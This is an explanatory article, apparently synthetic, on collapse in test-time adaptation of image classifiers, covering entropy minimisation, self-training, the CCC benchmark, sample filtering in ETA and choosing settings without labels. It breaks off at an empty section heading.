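# Reset, parameter restoration and sample filtering as safeguards against test-time adaptation collapse

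## How a model adapts to unlabelled test data, and how it collapses

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model while it is in use, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers. The images a classifier receives in use often differ from its training images because the weather changes, a sensor ages, or a hospital buys a different scanner. Accuracy then drops, and there are no labels for the new images. Adaptation trains the model on them without labels, and often recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. On long streams of changing data, though, the same updates can leave the model less accurate than it would have been without adaptation. Researchers call this collapse, and they have proposed many safeguards against it. Each safeguard should be judged by whether it limits the damage however long the stream runs, or only postpones it.

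Suppose a roadside camera has a classifier that sorts traffic into cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and that was trained on images from clear days. The model as shipped is the *source model*, and its weights are the *source weights*. The same model run on the same images without updates is the *frozen baseline*, which an adaptive version must beat to be worth using. One morning fog comes in, and by the afternoon it has turned to rain. The images arrive in batches, typically of 64, and the sequence of batches is the *stream*. The adaptive model makes one update, or *step*, per batch.

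### Entropy minimisation and the Tent step

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced. It trains the model to make more confident predictions, and it measures confidence by Shannon entropy. If the classifier assigns probability $p_c$ to class $c$, the entropy of that prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class, and largest when the probability is spread evenly (about 1.10 for three classes, with natural logarithms). A prediction of 70% car, 20% cyclist and 10% pedestrian has entropy 0.80, while one of 98%, 1% and 1% has entropy 0.11. Entropy minimisation adjusts the model's weights to lower this number. Computing it requires only the model's output, so no labels are needed.

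Wang and colleagues found that, on a corrupted version of the CIFAR-100 image set, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Tent therefore lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more confident, in the hope that they also become more correct.

The method touches very little of the network. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which put the signals in each channel on a common scale. Such a layer subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

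$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

The source model carries values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from clear-day images, and in fog they no longer fit. One step of Tent on a foggy batch goes like this:

1. The network ignores the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and computes new ones from the batch, layer by layer, on the way to its predictions.
2. It outputs those predictions.
3. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the batch's average entropy with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the optimiser moves each of them slightly downhill: $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, and likewise for $\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
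4. The new scales and shifts apply from the next batch on.

All other weights stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of only 0.00025 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). *Statistics-only adaptation* recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ without learning anything, so nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Learned scales and shifts do carry over, so when the test images change from foggy to rainy, the batch statistics adjust at once but $\gamma$ and $\beta$ still have the values learned from the foggy batches.

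On ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen artificial corruptions, such as fog, to the ImageNet test photographs at five severities, statistics-only adaptation had an error of 49.9% and Tent 44.0%. Each adaptation run was short, because such evaluations restart from the source weights for every corruption and severity, as Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *RDumb*. Wang and colleagues also reported a failure, in which a model trained on handwritten digits and then moved to photographs of house numbers had an error of 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent.

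### Self-training

In the second family of methods, *self-training*, the model labels the test images itself, then trains on these *pseudo-labels* as if they were human labels. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes the general loop, in which the method receives unlabelled samples, constructs pseudo-labels for them and takes one gradient step. In the simplest version, the pseudo-label is the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. Many methods instead take the pseudo-label from a *teacher* model, whose weights are a running average of those of the *student*, the model being trained.

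The two families are closely related. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes entropy minimisation as a kind of self-training on the model's predicted labels, and a simple calculation supports this. A network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose it assigns a foggy image probabilities of 70% for car, 20% for cyclist and 10% for pedestrian. A gradient step of size 1 on the pseudo-label "car" changes the three logits by +0.30, −0.20 and −0.10. The same step on the entropy changes them by +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15.

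On hesitant images they part company. At 35% car, 50% cyclist and 15% pedestrian, the pseudo-label raises "cyclist" by 0.50 and the entropy step by only 0.15. That is one argument for training only on pseudo-labels above some confidence threshold, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison. On corrupted CIFAR-100 at the highest severity, pseudo-labelling had an error of 41.2%, against 42.6% for statistics-only adaptation and 37.3% for Tent. (With a threshold of 60%, of course, the confident image would be the only one of these two to train the model. If the object is really a cyclist, that is bad luck.)

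### Why the objective permits collapse

The entropy of $p = (1, 0, 0)$ is 0, the lowest possible value. Any classifier that is fully confident on every image therefore minimizes this objective, whether it is always right, wrong a third of the time, or predicts "car" for every image. Self-training has the same problem, because a model that labels everything "car" and trains on those labels has no loss left to reduce.

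Wang and colleagues knew that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the leading class. They therefore optimised whole batches at once, over parameters that all the images share. This prevents the optimiser from sharpening each image's prediction in isolation, but shared parameters can still easily produce the same prediction for every image. In a plain chain of layers, setting every $\gamma$ in the last normalisation layer to zero makes that layer's output identical for all images.

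According to Chen and colleagues, a model can reach low entropy through two shortcuts. It can inflate its logits, which raises confidence without changing any prediction, or it can push all predictions towards one dominant class. Both effects grew when they tested a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) adapting with Tent to severe artificial snow. They conclude that filtering out unreliable samples reduces bad updates, but that a model can still minimise entropy on the remaining samples by giving the same answer for all of them.

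This invented example shows how a run collapses. Suppose the camera's model has only three adjustable numbers, which stand in for Tent's shared scales and shifts. Each is a shift added to one class's logit for every image. A foggy batch contains two cyclists. The model misclassifies the distant one as a car (70% car, 20% cyclist, 10% pedestrian) and classifies the near one correctly (35% car, 50% cyclist, 15% pedestrian). A gradient descent step on the entropy $H$ changes the logit of class $c$ by $\eta\,p_c(\log p_c + H)$, averaged over the batch. With step size $\eta = 1$ and the same batch at every step, the results are as follows.

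| Steps taken | Distant cyclist: car / cyclist | Near cyclist: car / cyclist | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% / 20% | 35% / 50% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 74% / 18% | 39% / 48% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 78% / 16% | 45% / 45% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 82% / 13% | 51% / 40% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 87% / 10% | 59% / 34% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 90% / 7% | 67% / 27% | 0.58 |

Entropy falls at every step, while accuracy drops from one out of two to none. The wrong prediction prevails because it is the more confident one. In the first step, the distant cyclist contributes +0.31 to the "car" logit and the near one −0.02. As the two predictions come to agree, the average contribution grows from 0.15 in the first step to 0.24 in the fifth. Predictions for images outside the batch also get worse. For example, the source model gave a pedestrian probabilities of 55% pedestrian, 30% car and 15% cyclist, but the adapted model gives 67% car.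 The shifts remain when the rain starts.

Adaptation can raise accuracy even when the model's initial predictions are wrong, so the example is too simple. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adapted a model to moderately noisy images after removing every image it had initially classified correctly, 45% of the set. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when all the images were included.

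Their explanation is geometrical. The network represents each image as a point, its *embedding*, and entropy minimisation pulls these points into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to the embeddings of the training images, and accuracy rises. Later the clusters drift away, and accuracy falls. Over runs of up to 50,000 iterations on three collections of corrupted images, the clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. The loss of accuracy instead tracked the drift, with a correlation of −0.79 between drift and accuracy.

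A model can make many wrong predictions without collapsing. It seems to matter more whether the errors favour the same class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet model that labelled 25.5% of severely fogged photographs "geyser" before any adaptation, when the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser". Under moderate Gaussian noise, the predictions were nearly balanced across classes at the start and stayed so, with no class above 0.3% at the end.

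The same pattern appeared in microscope images of breast tissue. A model from one hospital classified 85.0% of another hospital's images as normal, when 49.6% actually were, and adaptation raised that share to 100%. On a third hospital's images, adaptation lowered the share from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%.

Nielen and colleagues call this initial skew the root cause of collapse. The shift pushes the embeddings of different classes together while the boundaries between classes stay where they were. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster, and each step starts from a more skewed model than the last. Four before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence that the skew is the root cause, but they fit the arithmetic above and explain why the same method can help under one shift and ruin the model under another.

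### What a collapsing run looks like

"Collapse" has two senses in the literature. In *RDumb*, a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen baseline. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a model that assigns all inputs to the same class. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives a formal version of this narrower sense, in which some classes still occur in the stream but the probability that the model predicts any of them tends to zero.

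A model can collapse in one sense but not the other. Its accuracy can fall below the frozen baseline while its predictions remain varied. Conversely, a model that always predicts "car" is right every time on an hour of motorway traffic, though a constant prediction would be right only 0.1% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes. From here on, collapse without a qualifier means accuracy below the frozen baseline.

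Niu and colleagues observed the narrow kind of collapse when they ran entropy minimisation on ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so does not depend on the rest of the batch. At every step they recorded the predicted classes and the *gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the loss on the batch changes with the trainable weights. At the highest severity, 5, the predictions narrowed to a single class. As this began, the gradient norm rose suddenly and then fell to almost zero. At severity 3, the norm stayed in a stable range and the model worked well.

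The fall follows from the formula, because $p_c(\log p_c + H)$ vanishes for every class once one probability reaches 1. The objective that drove the model into this state then provides no gradient to move it out. Hoang and colleagues consider such a model irrecoverable unless all its parameters are reset to their source values.

The rise in gradient size is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues take it as a sign that certain noisy samples with large gradients disturb the adaptation, and they built their safeguards on that diagnosis. But the gradient also grew in the two-cyclist example, where no new samples arrived, because the predictions came to agree. Large gradients may therefore be partly a symptom of collapse.

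In a follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild*, the same group (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the network's internal features during the same kind of run. The features' bias towards particular classes grew at an accelerating rate early on. The correlation between feature dimensions stayed flat while accuracy was still improving, then jumped when the model collapsed. This sequence fits the account of Nielen and colleagues fairly well. Because these measurements require no labels, they could serve as a warning signal.

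Self-training can fail more slowly. Hoang and colleagues noted that a surveillance camera records the same lighting conditions day after day, so they ran a model through the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images twenty times. The model adapted using RoTTA, a self-training method designed for changing streams. It did well for the first few passes, but then its error rose above the source model's.

To find out what drives this, they analysed a classifier with two bell-shaped classes that updates its estimate of each class from its own pseudo-labels, and they flipped some of those labels from class 1 to class 0. In the collapsed state, class 0 covers all the data. Each update moves the estimates by an amount proportional to the update rate $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ does not appear in the condition for drifting the wrong way, which compares the share of wrong labels with how far the estimate has already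 moved. In this model, slower updates therefore delay collapse but do not prevent it unless they also lower the error rate.

### A toy model with both outcomes

Real networks are too complicated to show exactly why one run stays stable and another collapses, so Press and colleagues built a simpler case in an appendix to *RDumb*. The data are points in a plane from two classes, centred at −1 and +1 along one axis, with a variance of 1 along that axis and 0.03 along the other. The distribution shift rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. The model is a batch-normalisation layer followed by one linear layer. After the model is trained on clean data, entropy minimisation updates only the two normalisation scales, for 60,000 steps, each using all 300,000 points.

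When the strong component of the added noise has a variance of 4, the model finds the direction that separates the classes and stays there. With a variance of 25 and everything else unchanged, accuracy also improves at first, but the model then moves through the region of high accuracy to a state of low entropy and low accuracy. A prediction is confident when its point lies far from the decision line, and the two scales together set the angle of that line. Widely scattered noise puts many points far out, so turning the line to separate points by their noise produces more confident predictions than separating them by class.

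One fixed shift and enough steps can cause this collapse, even without changing weather, small batches or an unlucky order of images. In both cases, anyone who had stopped measuring early would have recorded a success. Neither the toy model nor the shape of the objective makes collapse inevitable. Press and colleagues ran Tent without any safeguard for 100 million images on corrupted CIFAR-10 and it did not collapse, though it did on ImageNet streams of only 7.5 million images.

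The toy model also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing. Press and colleagues looked for this growth in a ResNet-50 on a long stream of gradually changing corruptions. They found it in every layer, but it became apparent only after accuracy had collapsed. They conclude that penalizing large weights is not enough to avoid collapse.

### Four kinds of safeguard

*Filtering* updates the model using only selected images, usually those with low-entropy predictions. *Softened updates* move the weights towards regions where a bad batch changes the loss only slightly. *Averaging and restoration* keep the weights near earlier values. Averaging uses a slowly updated teacher model, while restoration returns a few weights to their source values at every step (0.1% of them in CoTTA). A *reset* returns all the adapted weights, or whole layers, to their source values at once, either on a fixed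 schedule or when a label-free measurement crosses a threshold.

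## Setting the criterion and building a long enough test stream

Anyone comparing these safeguards first has to choose a criterion. The four candidates are how far the adapted weights move from the source weights, how far accuracy falls below the frozen baseline, how long a bad episode lasts, and the average accuracy over the whole stream. A safeguard that improves one of these may not improve the others.

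### Distance, depth, duration and average

Distance from the source weights is the easiest to control because measuring it takes no labels, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In the traffic classifier with one adjustable shift per class, adding 5 to all three logits moves the weights 8.7 units from their source values but changes no prediction, since the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Raising "car" by 0.18 and lowering "cyclist" by 0.18 moves the weights only 0.25 units, yet the model now classifies the near cyclist as a car, where it previously gave "cyclist" 50% and "car" 35%. A cap on distance would guarantee a limit on accuracy loss only if we knew the worst accuracy possible within it, and nobody knows that for a deep network.

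Penalising drift from the source weights more strongly does not reliably help either. When Press and colleagues doubled the strength of a penalty that keeps a vision transformer (an image network built on attention) near its source weights, accuracy on a long stream fell from 38.5% to 16.5%. The frozen model scored 42.0%.

Depth, duration and average can also rank the same runs differently. Suppose we compare three invented adaptive runs over a ten-hour day, throughout which the frozen model gets 60% of images right.

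| Run | Accuracy | Deepest loss | Time below frozen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, except for one hour at 10% | 50 points | 1 hour | 64% |
| B | 58% all day | 2 points | 10 hours | 58% |
| C | 75% for five hours, then 50% | 10 points | 5 hours, still going | 62.5% |

Run A has the best average but also the worst single hour, so it would suit someone sorting holiday photographs but probably not someone steering a vehicle. Run C beats the frozen baseline on average, even though its model had collapsed by mid-afternoon and showed no sign of recovering. Resetting the model every hour would limit how long the weights that caused a bad hour stay in use, but not how bad that hour is.

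### Bounding the damage or delaying it

Let $f_t$ be the accuracy of the frozen baseline around time $t$, and $a_t$ that of the adaptive model. A safeguard *bounds* the depth of the loss if there is a number $D$, known in advance, such that

$$f_t - a_t \le D \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the stream runs. It bounds the duration if no unbroken spell with $a_t < f_t$ can last longer than some known $L$. It *delays* the damage if collapse still comes, only later. To be worth anything, $D$ has to be smaller than the frozen accuracy, since no model can score below zero.

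Some limits follow from the algorithm and need no experiment to confirm. If a system returns to its source weights every 1,000 steps, the batches before a reset cannot affect the weights after it. This does not limit how long poor performance can last, because the model could fail again immediately after each reset, and the bad episodes would then run together. Ruling this out requires evidence about how the model behaves in the first steps after a reset.

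For other methods, we know only that they have not failed yet. In *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren (2022) adapted a model trained on photographs to paintings, clip art and sketches in turn, and repeated the cycle many times. Tent soon deteriorated, while CoTTA, which restores a few source weights at every step, kept improving. They still declined to call CoTTA stable. They argued that a deployed model may run indefinitely, so an experiment of fixed length supports few conclusions, and that a slower-moving average of the weights might only postpone the decline. A year later, Press and colleagues ran CoTTA on a much longer stream, with different images and settings, and it scored below the frozen baseline at all three levels of difficulty.

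That longer stream has 7.5 million images per run. A camera would take 69 hours to process that many if it adapted on 30 frames a second, or 87 days at one frame a second.

### Why the older stream missed collapses

Before that, researchers usually tested long-run stability on CIN-C (Concatenated ImageNet-C), which places the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions one after another at the highest severity. Each corruption has 50,000 images, for a total of 750,000. Press and colleagues found three faults in this benchmark.

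CIN-C is too short to reliably reveal collapse. ETA, a method that trains only on selected images, averaged 43.8% accuracy on it, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of collapse. On CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), the benchmark built to replace CIN-C, ETA averaged 1.1% at medium difficulty, compared with 17.3% for the frozen model. CoTTA's accuracy was visibly declining on CIN-C, but the stream ended too early to show whether it would level off above the frozen model's accuracy or fall below it.

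The difficulty of CIN-C also varies greatly between corruptions, so when accuracy drops, the model may be deteriorating or may just have reached a harder corruption. Results also depend on the order of the corruptions. Tent averaged 15.6% over ten orders, with a spread of 3.5 points, so a researcher who tried only one order could easily have seen it finish above the frozen model's 18.0%.

Finally, every change in CIN-C is abrupt, whereas dusk, rain and dust on a lens come on gradually. A method that handles sudden changes may not handle gradual ones.

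The ETA result only partly held when Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many methods in a single code base for *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. ETA averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, slightly above the frozen model's 16.9%, with a spread of 6.9 points between runs. It still collapsed to 0.3% at the hardest level. So two careful groups can disagree about whether a method collapses on a given stream, although both found a collapse that had not appeared on CIN-C.

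### Building CCC

CCC keeps the difficulty for a frozen model nearly constant while the corruptions change, so that a lasting fall in accuracy points to the adaptation. Press and colleagues generate a run like this:

1. Each image receives two corruptions, one on top of the other. The severity of each ranges from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which makes 21 levels, and so 441 combinations for a given ordered pair of corruptions.
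2. A frozen ResNet-50 classifies 5,000 photographs under every combination. With 210 ordered pairs, that comes to 463 million corrupted images. The result is a map of how hard each combination is.
3. The researchers set a target accuracy for the frozen model: about 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard).
4. The program draws two corruptions, say zoom blur and snow, and looks for a path from blur alone to snow alone. Every move along the path either lowers the blur by 0.25 or raises the snow by 0.25. Of the possible paths, the program takes the one whose average frozen accuracy lies closest to the target.
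5. At each point on the path it draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, crops and flips them at random, and corrupts them. This number sets the speed of change.
6. Snow then becomes the fading corruption in the next pair, and the process repeats until the run has 7.5 million images.

Three speeds and three random orderings give nine runs at each difficulty, 27 in all. A path has 23 points on average on CCC-Easy and 34 on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard it always has the maximum of 41, so every transition there is between two corruptions at full strength. On CCC-Medium at the middle speed, one transition takes about 68,000 images and a run contains about 110 transitions, whereas CIN-C changes corruption only fourteen times.

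CCC also has limits. The validation set contains only 50,000 photographs, so each appears about 150 times in a run, usually with a different crop and corruption. The corruptions are artificial and the classes are balanced, so skewed, natural and hostile streams need separate tests. Length alone does not expose every weakness either, as Tent's long stable run on CIFAR-10 showed.

### Streams that repeat and streams that change irregularly

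A recurring stream, like the one Hoang and colleagues used, exposes the model to the same conditions repeatedly. Because the fog is the same on the first and twentieth visits, a difference in performance between them can't be due to a difference in difficulty.

Lim and colleagues built two such streams, which visit each domain 20 times. One repeats the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the source model scores below 10%. The other repeats the four domains of ImageNet-D109, a 109-class dataset, on which the source model scores below 50%. On ImageNet-D109, ETA fell from 41.2% at the first visit to 34.2% at the twentieth. It was still 1.7 points above the frozen model's 32.5%, and twenty visits are too few to show whether it would have fallen to that level. On the repeating corruptions, ETA improved from 30.6% to 35.8% even though it collapses on CCC-Hard, so this stream is evidently a milder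 test than one run of CCC.

After each cycle, Kerssies and colleagues also tested a copy of the adapted model on held-out images of the kind the source model had trained on, then discarded the copy so that the running model never adapted to those images. In a single pass from paintings through three other styles, Tent's accuracy on paintings dropped from 97.4% to 92.0%. A roadside camera has to work once the fog lifts, but a test stream that never returns to clear weather would not reveal such a loss.

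If test conditions change at fixed intervals, a safeguard that acts at fixed intervals may also do well by coincidence. Lim and colleagues therefore made a variant of CCC that draws the duration of each corruption at random from 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 batches. For the repeating corruptions, they also tried a protocol called Continual Dynamic Change, in which both the switches and the durations are random. On the irregular CCC-Hard, a fixed reset schedule slightly harmed a method that it had helped on the regular version.

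### Two baselines

Press and colleagues report these average accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50. The CCC figures are means over nine runs.

| | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics-only adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.51 |

Tent recomputes the same batch statistics as the frozen baseline, so its learned scales and shifts account for the drop in accuracy from 42.6% to 3.9% on CCC-Easy. On CCC-Hard, Tent scored only one point below the baseline, but the baseline's own accuracy was just 1.5%. The Easy and Medium levels therefore give a better measure of how much accuracy a method loses.

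Statistics-only adaptation is a harder baseline to beat than the frozen model, scoring 5 to 11 points higher on CCC. Kerssies and colleagues point out that it also cannot accumulate errors, since nothing carries over between batches. An adaptive method that scored 38% on CCC-Easy would beat the frozen model but still do worse than statistics-only adaptation, which involves no learning.

This baseline has weaknesses too. It limits how long an error lasts but not how large it is, so its accuracy on a single batch can fall below the frozen model's. Kerssies and colleagues found that the benefit grew with batch size, and that small batches could reduce accuracy because they give poor estimates of the mean and variance. Even with batches of 400, accuracy on clip art fell from 55.5% to 54.3%. A standard vision transformer has no batch-normalisation layers, so of the two baselines, only the frozen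 model can be used.

### What to report

Most results tables give a single average, which can hide a collapse. Suppose a model scores 50% for the first 6 million images of a CCC-Easy run and 1% for the remaining 1.5 million. Its average is 40.2%, above the frozen model's 34.1%. A plot of cumulative accuracy has the same problem, because it would still end at 40.2%.

Measuring accuracy in successive windows shows when it falls, but the windows have to be large enough. A model with a steady accuracy of 34% has a sampling error of about 6 points on one batch of 64 images. Over the 117,000 batches of a CCC run, it should get seven or fewer images right in two or three batches by chance. With windows of 1,000 batches, the error shrinks to 0.2 points, and the lowest window accuracy becomes meaningful. Results for the frozen baseline and statistics-only adaptation should cover the same windows,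 so that a reader can see how large any shortfall is and how long it lasts.

Results should also include every run. One method that Press and colleagues tested, SLR, averaged 22.2% on CCC-Easy with a spread of 18.4 points over nine runs. Some runs probably did well while others failed almost completely, so the mean doesn't describe either group. Averaging over benchmarks can also hide collapse. ETA collapsed on two of their five test streams, but its mean over all five was 25.8%, better than the frozen model's 20.5%.

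### Choosing settings without labels

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, but a deployed system has no labels for choosing them. Benchmarks have labels, but using them to choose settings produces results that no user could rely on. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, observe that most papers report their final settings without explaining how they chose them. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark study of ten algorithms, found good settings hard to choose even with the test labels, because each update depends on the batches before it.

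Picking the setting with the lowest entropy requires no labels, but it is unreliable because entropy can keep falling while the model collapses, which is also why entropy minimisation itself can fail. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) describes runs on batches with few classes in which entropy kept falling at all three learning rates tried, although the model was collapsing at two of them. The collapse was visible only in the accuracy, which requires labels to measure.

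Cygert and colleagues compared several ways of choosing hyperparameters for seven adaptation methods on five datasets. For Tent, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, which gave these percentage accuracies on two sets of corrupted images.

| Basis for choosing Tent's settings | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| (Frozen baseline) | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 1.5 |
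| Most consistent predictions on altered copies of an image | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Accuracy on a different corrupted dataset | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 59.2 | 30.3 |
| Accuracy on all test images | 60.2 | 31.4 |

Selecting settings by entropy led to a collapsed model on both datasets, while the other selection methods looked harmless at this stream length. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, the settings carried over from the other dataset gave 28.7% accuracy, far below the frozen baseline, while the best available settings gave 60.4%. Tent could have stayed stable throughout the longer stream, but a user without labels could not have known which settings to choose.

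Press and colleagues had a similar problem with EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the source weights. A weak penalty worked best on streams of 750,000 images with corruptions held back for tuning. On CCC-Hard, however, its accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 8.7% for the default penalty, which was twenty times as strong. They kept the default because it did better on CCC, so they too used test labels to choose.

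A few labels from the real stream help a lot. With 100 of them, Cygert and colleagues mostly found settings within one percentage point of the best, though they drew the images at random from the whole test set, which someone setting up a new camera cannot do. With a hundred labels, an accuracy near 60% can be measured only to within about 5 points, but that is enough to recognise a model at 5%. Labelled source images, where available, can also reveal a collapsed model, though they rarely identify the best settings.

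Recent work often does no tuning on the test data. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of electrical brain activity, uses fixed settings based on each method's published defaults, on the grounds that tuning for each dataset would leak information from the withheld labels. This treats all methods alike, but the defaults were chosen on other data, often with much shorter streams.

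*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes tuning on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions and then using the same settings on other datasets. Lim and colleagues did much the same with harder data, choosing all their settings on 5% of one held-out CCC-Hard split. A builder with labelled source photographs can do the same by corrupting them, joining them into a stream at least as long as the system will run between inspections, and choosing the settings on that stream. How well those settings work in deployment depends on how closely the artificial corruptions resemble those in the camera's images.

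## Choosing which samples may update the model

Once the test stream is ready, a builder can first control which images train the model. A filter excludes some images from the update, but the model still classifies all of them.

Much later work builds on the filter in ETA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They based it on an experiment in which they ranked noisy ImageNet photographs by the entropy of the model's predictions, ran Tent on different fractions from either end of the ranking, and tested each adapted model on all the photographs. Training on low-entropy images helped more, and adding the highest-entropy images lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. They also wanted to save computation, since an image that does not train the model needs no backpropagation.

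### Two tests and a weight

For each batch, ETA works as follows.

1. The model predicts class probabilities $p$ for every image, and the method computes the entropy $H$ of each prediction.
2. The filter drops every image whose entropy reaches the threshold $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
3. It compares each remaining prediction with a running average $m$ of earlier predictions. If their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors with no overlap) is 0.05 or more, it drops the image.
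4. Each image that is left gets the weight $w = e^{E_0 - H}$, and the optimiser takes Tent's step on the weighted entropies.
5. The running average moves a tenth of the way towards the mean prediction of the batch.

With 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76. An image with entropy 1.0 gets a weight of about 5.8, one with entropy 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with entropy 3.0 gets 0. A completely certain prediction would get nearly 16, but this makes little difference because the gradient of the entropy vanishes there. To show which images have the most influence, the table assumes that the model gives one class most of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. The last two columns show how far a gradient step of size 1 raises that class's logit, without and with the weight.

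| Probability of leading class | Entropy | Weight | Unweighted rise | Weighted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.13 | 14.0 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 5.7 | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 1.88 | 2.4 | 1.33 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.68 | 1.1 | 1.63 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 3.44 | 0 | 1.76 | 0 |

Tent would learn most from the 60% prediction. ETA ignores it and learns most from predictions that are about 90% sure.

The entropy threshold is lenient on its own. An image passes even when the model splits its prediction equally among fifteen classes, which gives an entropy of 2.71. The similarity test is stricter than it looks. If the running average is spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, a prediction passes only when the sum of its squared probabilities exceeds 0.4. That requires a probability of about 63% for the leading class if the rest is spread thinly over the others. The fifteen-class prediction fails this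 test because its similarity to the average, 0.12, is too high.

The similarity test also works against the dominance of any one class. Suppose the share of "geyser" in the running average grows while the other classes split the rest evenly. Once that share exceeds about 0.16%, compared with an equal share of 0.1%, the filter drops every fully confident "geyser" prediction. This seems like the right protection against a model that labels everything "geyser".

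On photographs with severe Gaussian noise, Tent had an error rate of 71.6%. The entropy threshold and weight reduced it to 65.7%. Adding the similarity test reduced it to 65.0%, and only 19,121 of the 50,000 images were then used to update the model. Nearly all the gain in accuracy therefore came from the entropy threshold and weight, and the similarity test mostly saved computation, at least on a run this short.

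Niu and colleagues chose the factor of 0.4 in the threshold after testing values from 0.20 to 0.55 on the same noisy photographs. Values between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. Lower values left too few images to learn from, and higher ones let in harmful images. Press and colleagues later ran EATA, which has the same filter, on CCC with a factor of 0.7, and accuracy fell almost to chance at all three levels of difficulty.

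### Confident mistakes

The filter relies on the confidence of the same model it is supposed to protect, and a model can be confidently wrong. In the figures above, the entropy test alone let 26,694 noisy photographs update the model, which classified 17,150 of all 50,000 (34.3%) correctly. Even if all 17,150 passed the test, the model misclassified the other 9,544, or 36% of the images it trained on. It still improved, much like a model in *The Entropy Enigma* that trained on images it had initially misclassified.

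A badly placed threshold can be worse than no filter. In the earlier example with two cyclists, the wrong prediction had an entropy of 0.80 and the correct one had an entropy of 1.00. A threshold of 0.9 would let only the wrong prediction through. If the update averages over the images that pass, the "car" logit would rise by 0.34 in the first step, compared with 0.15 when the model trains on both images.

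ETA's own rule gives a threshold of 0.44 for three classes, so it would reject both cyclists. But the threshold stays fixed while the model's confidence grows. Suppose a long run of real cars, all correctly classified, raises the shift for "car" as far as the fifth step of that example did. The distant cyclist is then 90% "car", with an entropy of about 0.39, and it passes. No wrong label was needed to get there. (The similarity test might stop it, if cars have filled the running average by then, but it would also stop the real cars.)

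*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows the same weakness on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. In the training images, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, so a model learns to rely on the background and is misled when it changes. In the group of images that the model handled worst, it was least accurate on the quarter with the lowest entropy, so a filter that keeps low-entropy images would keep the wrong ones. Accuracy in this group was 64.9% for the frozen model, 54.1% with Tent, which minimises entropy without filtering, and 52.4% with EATA, which adds a filter.

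### Checking what a prediction depends on

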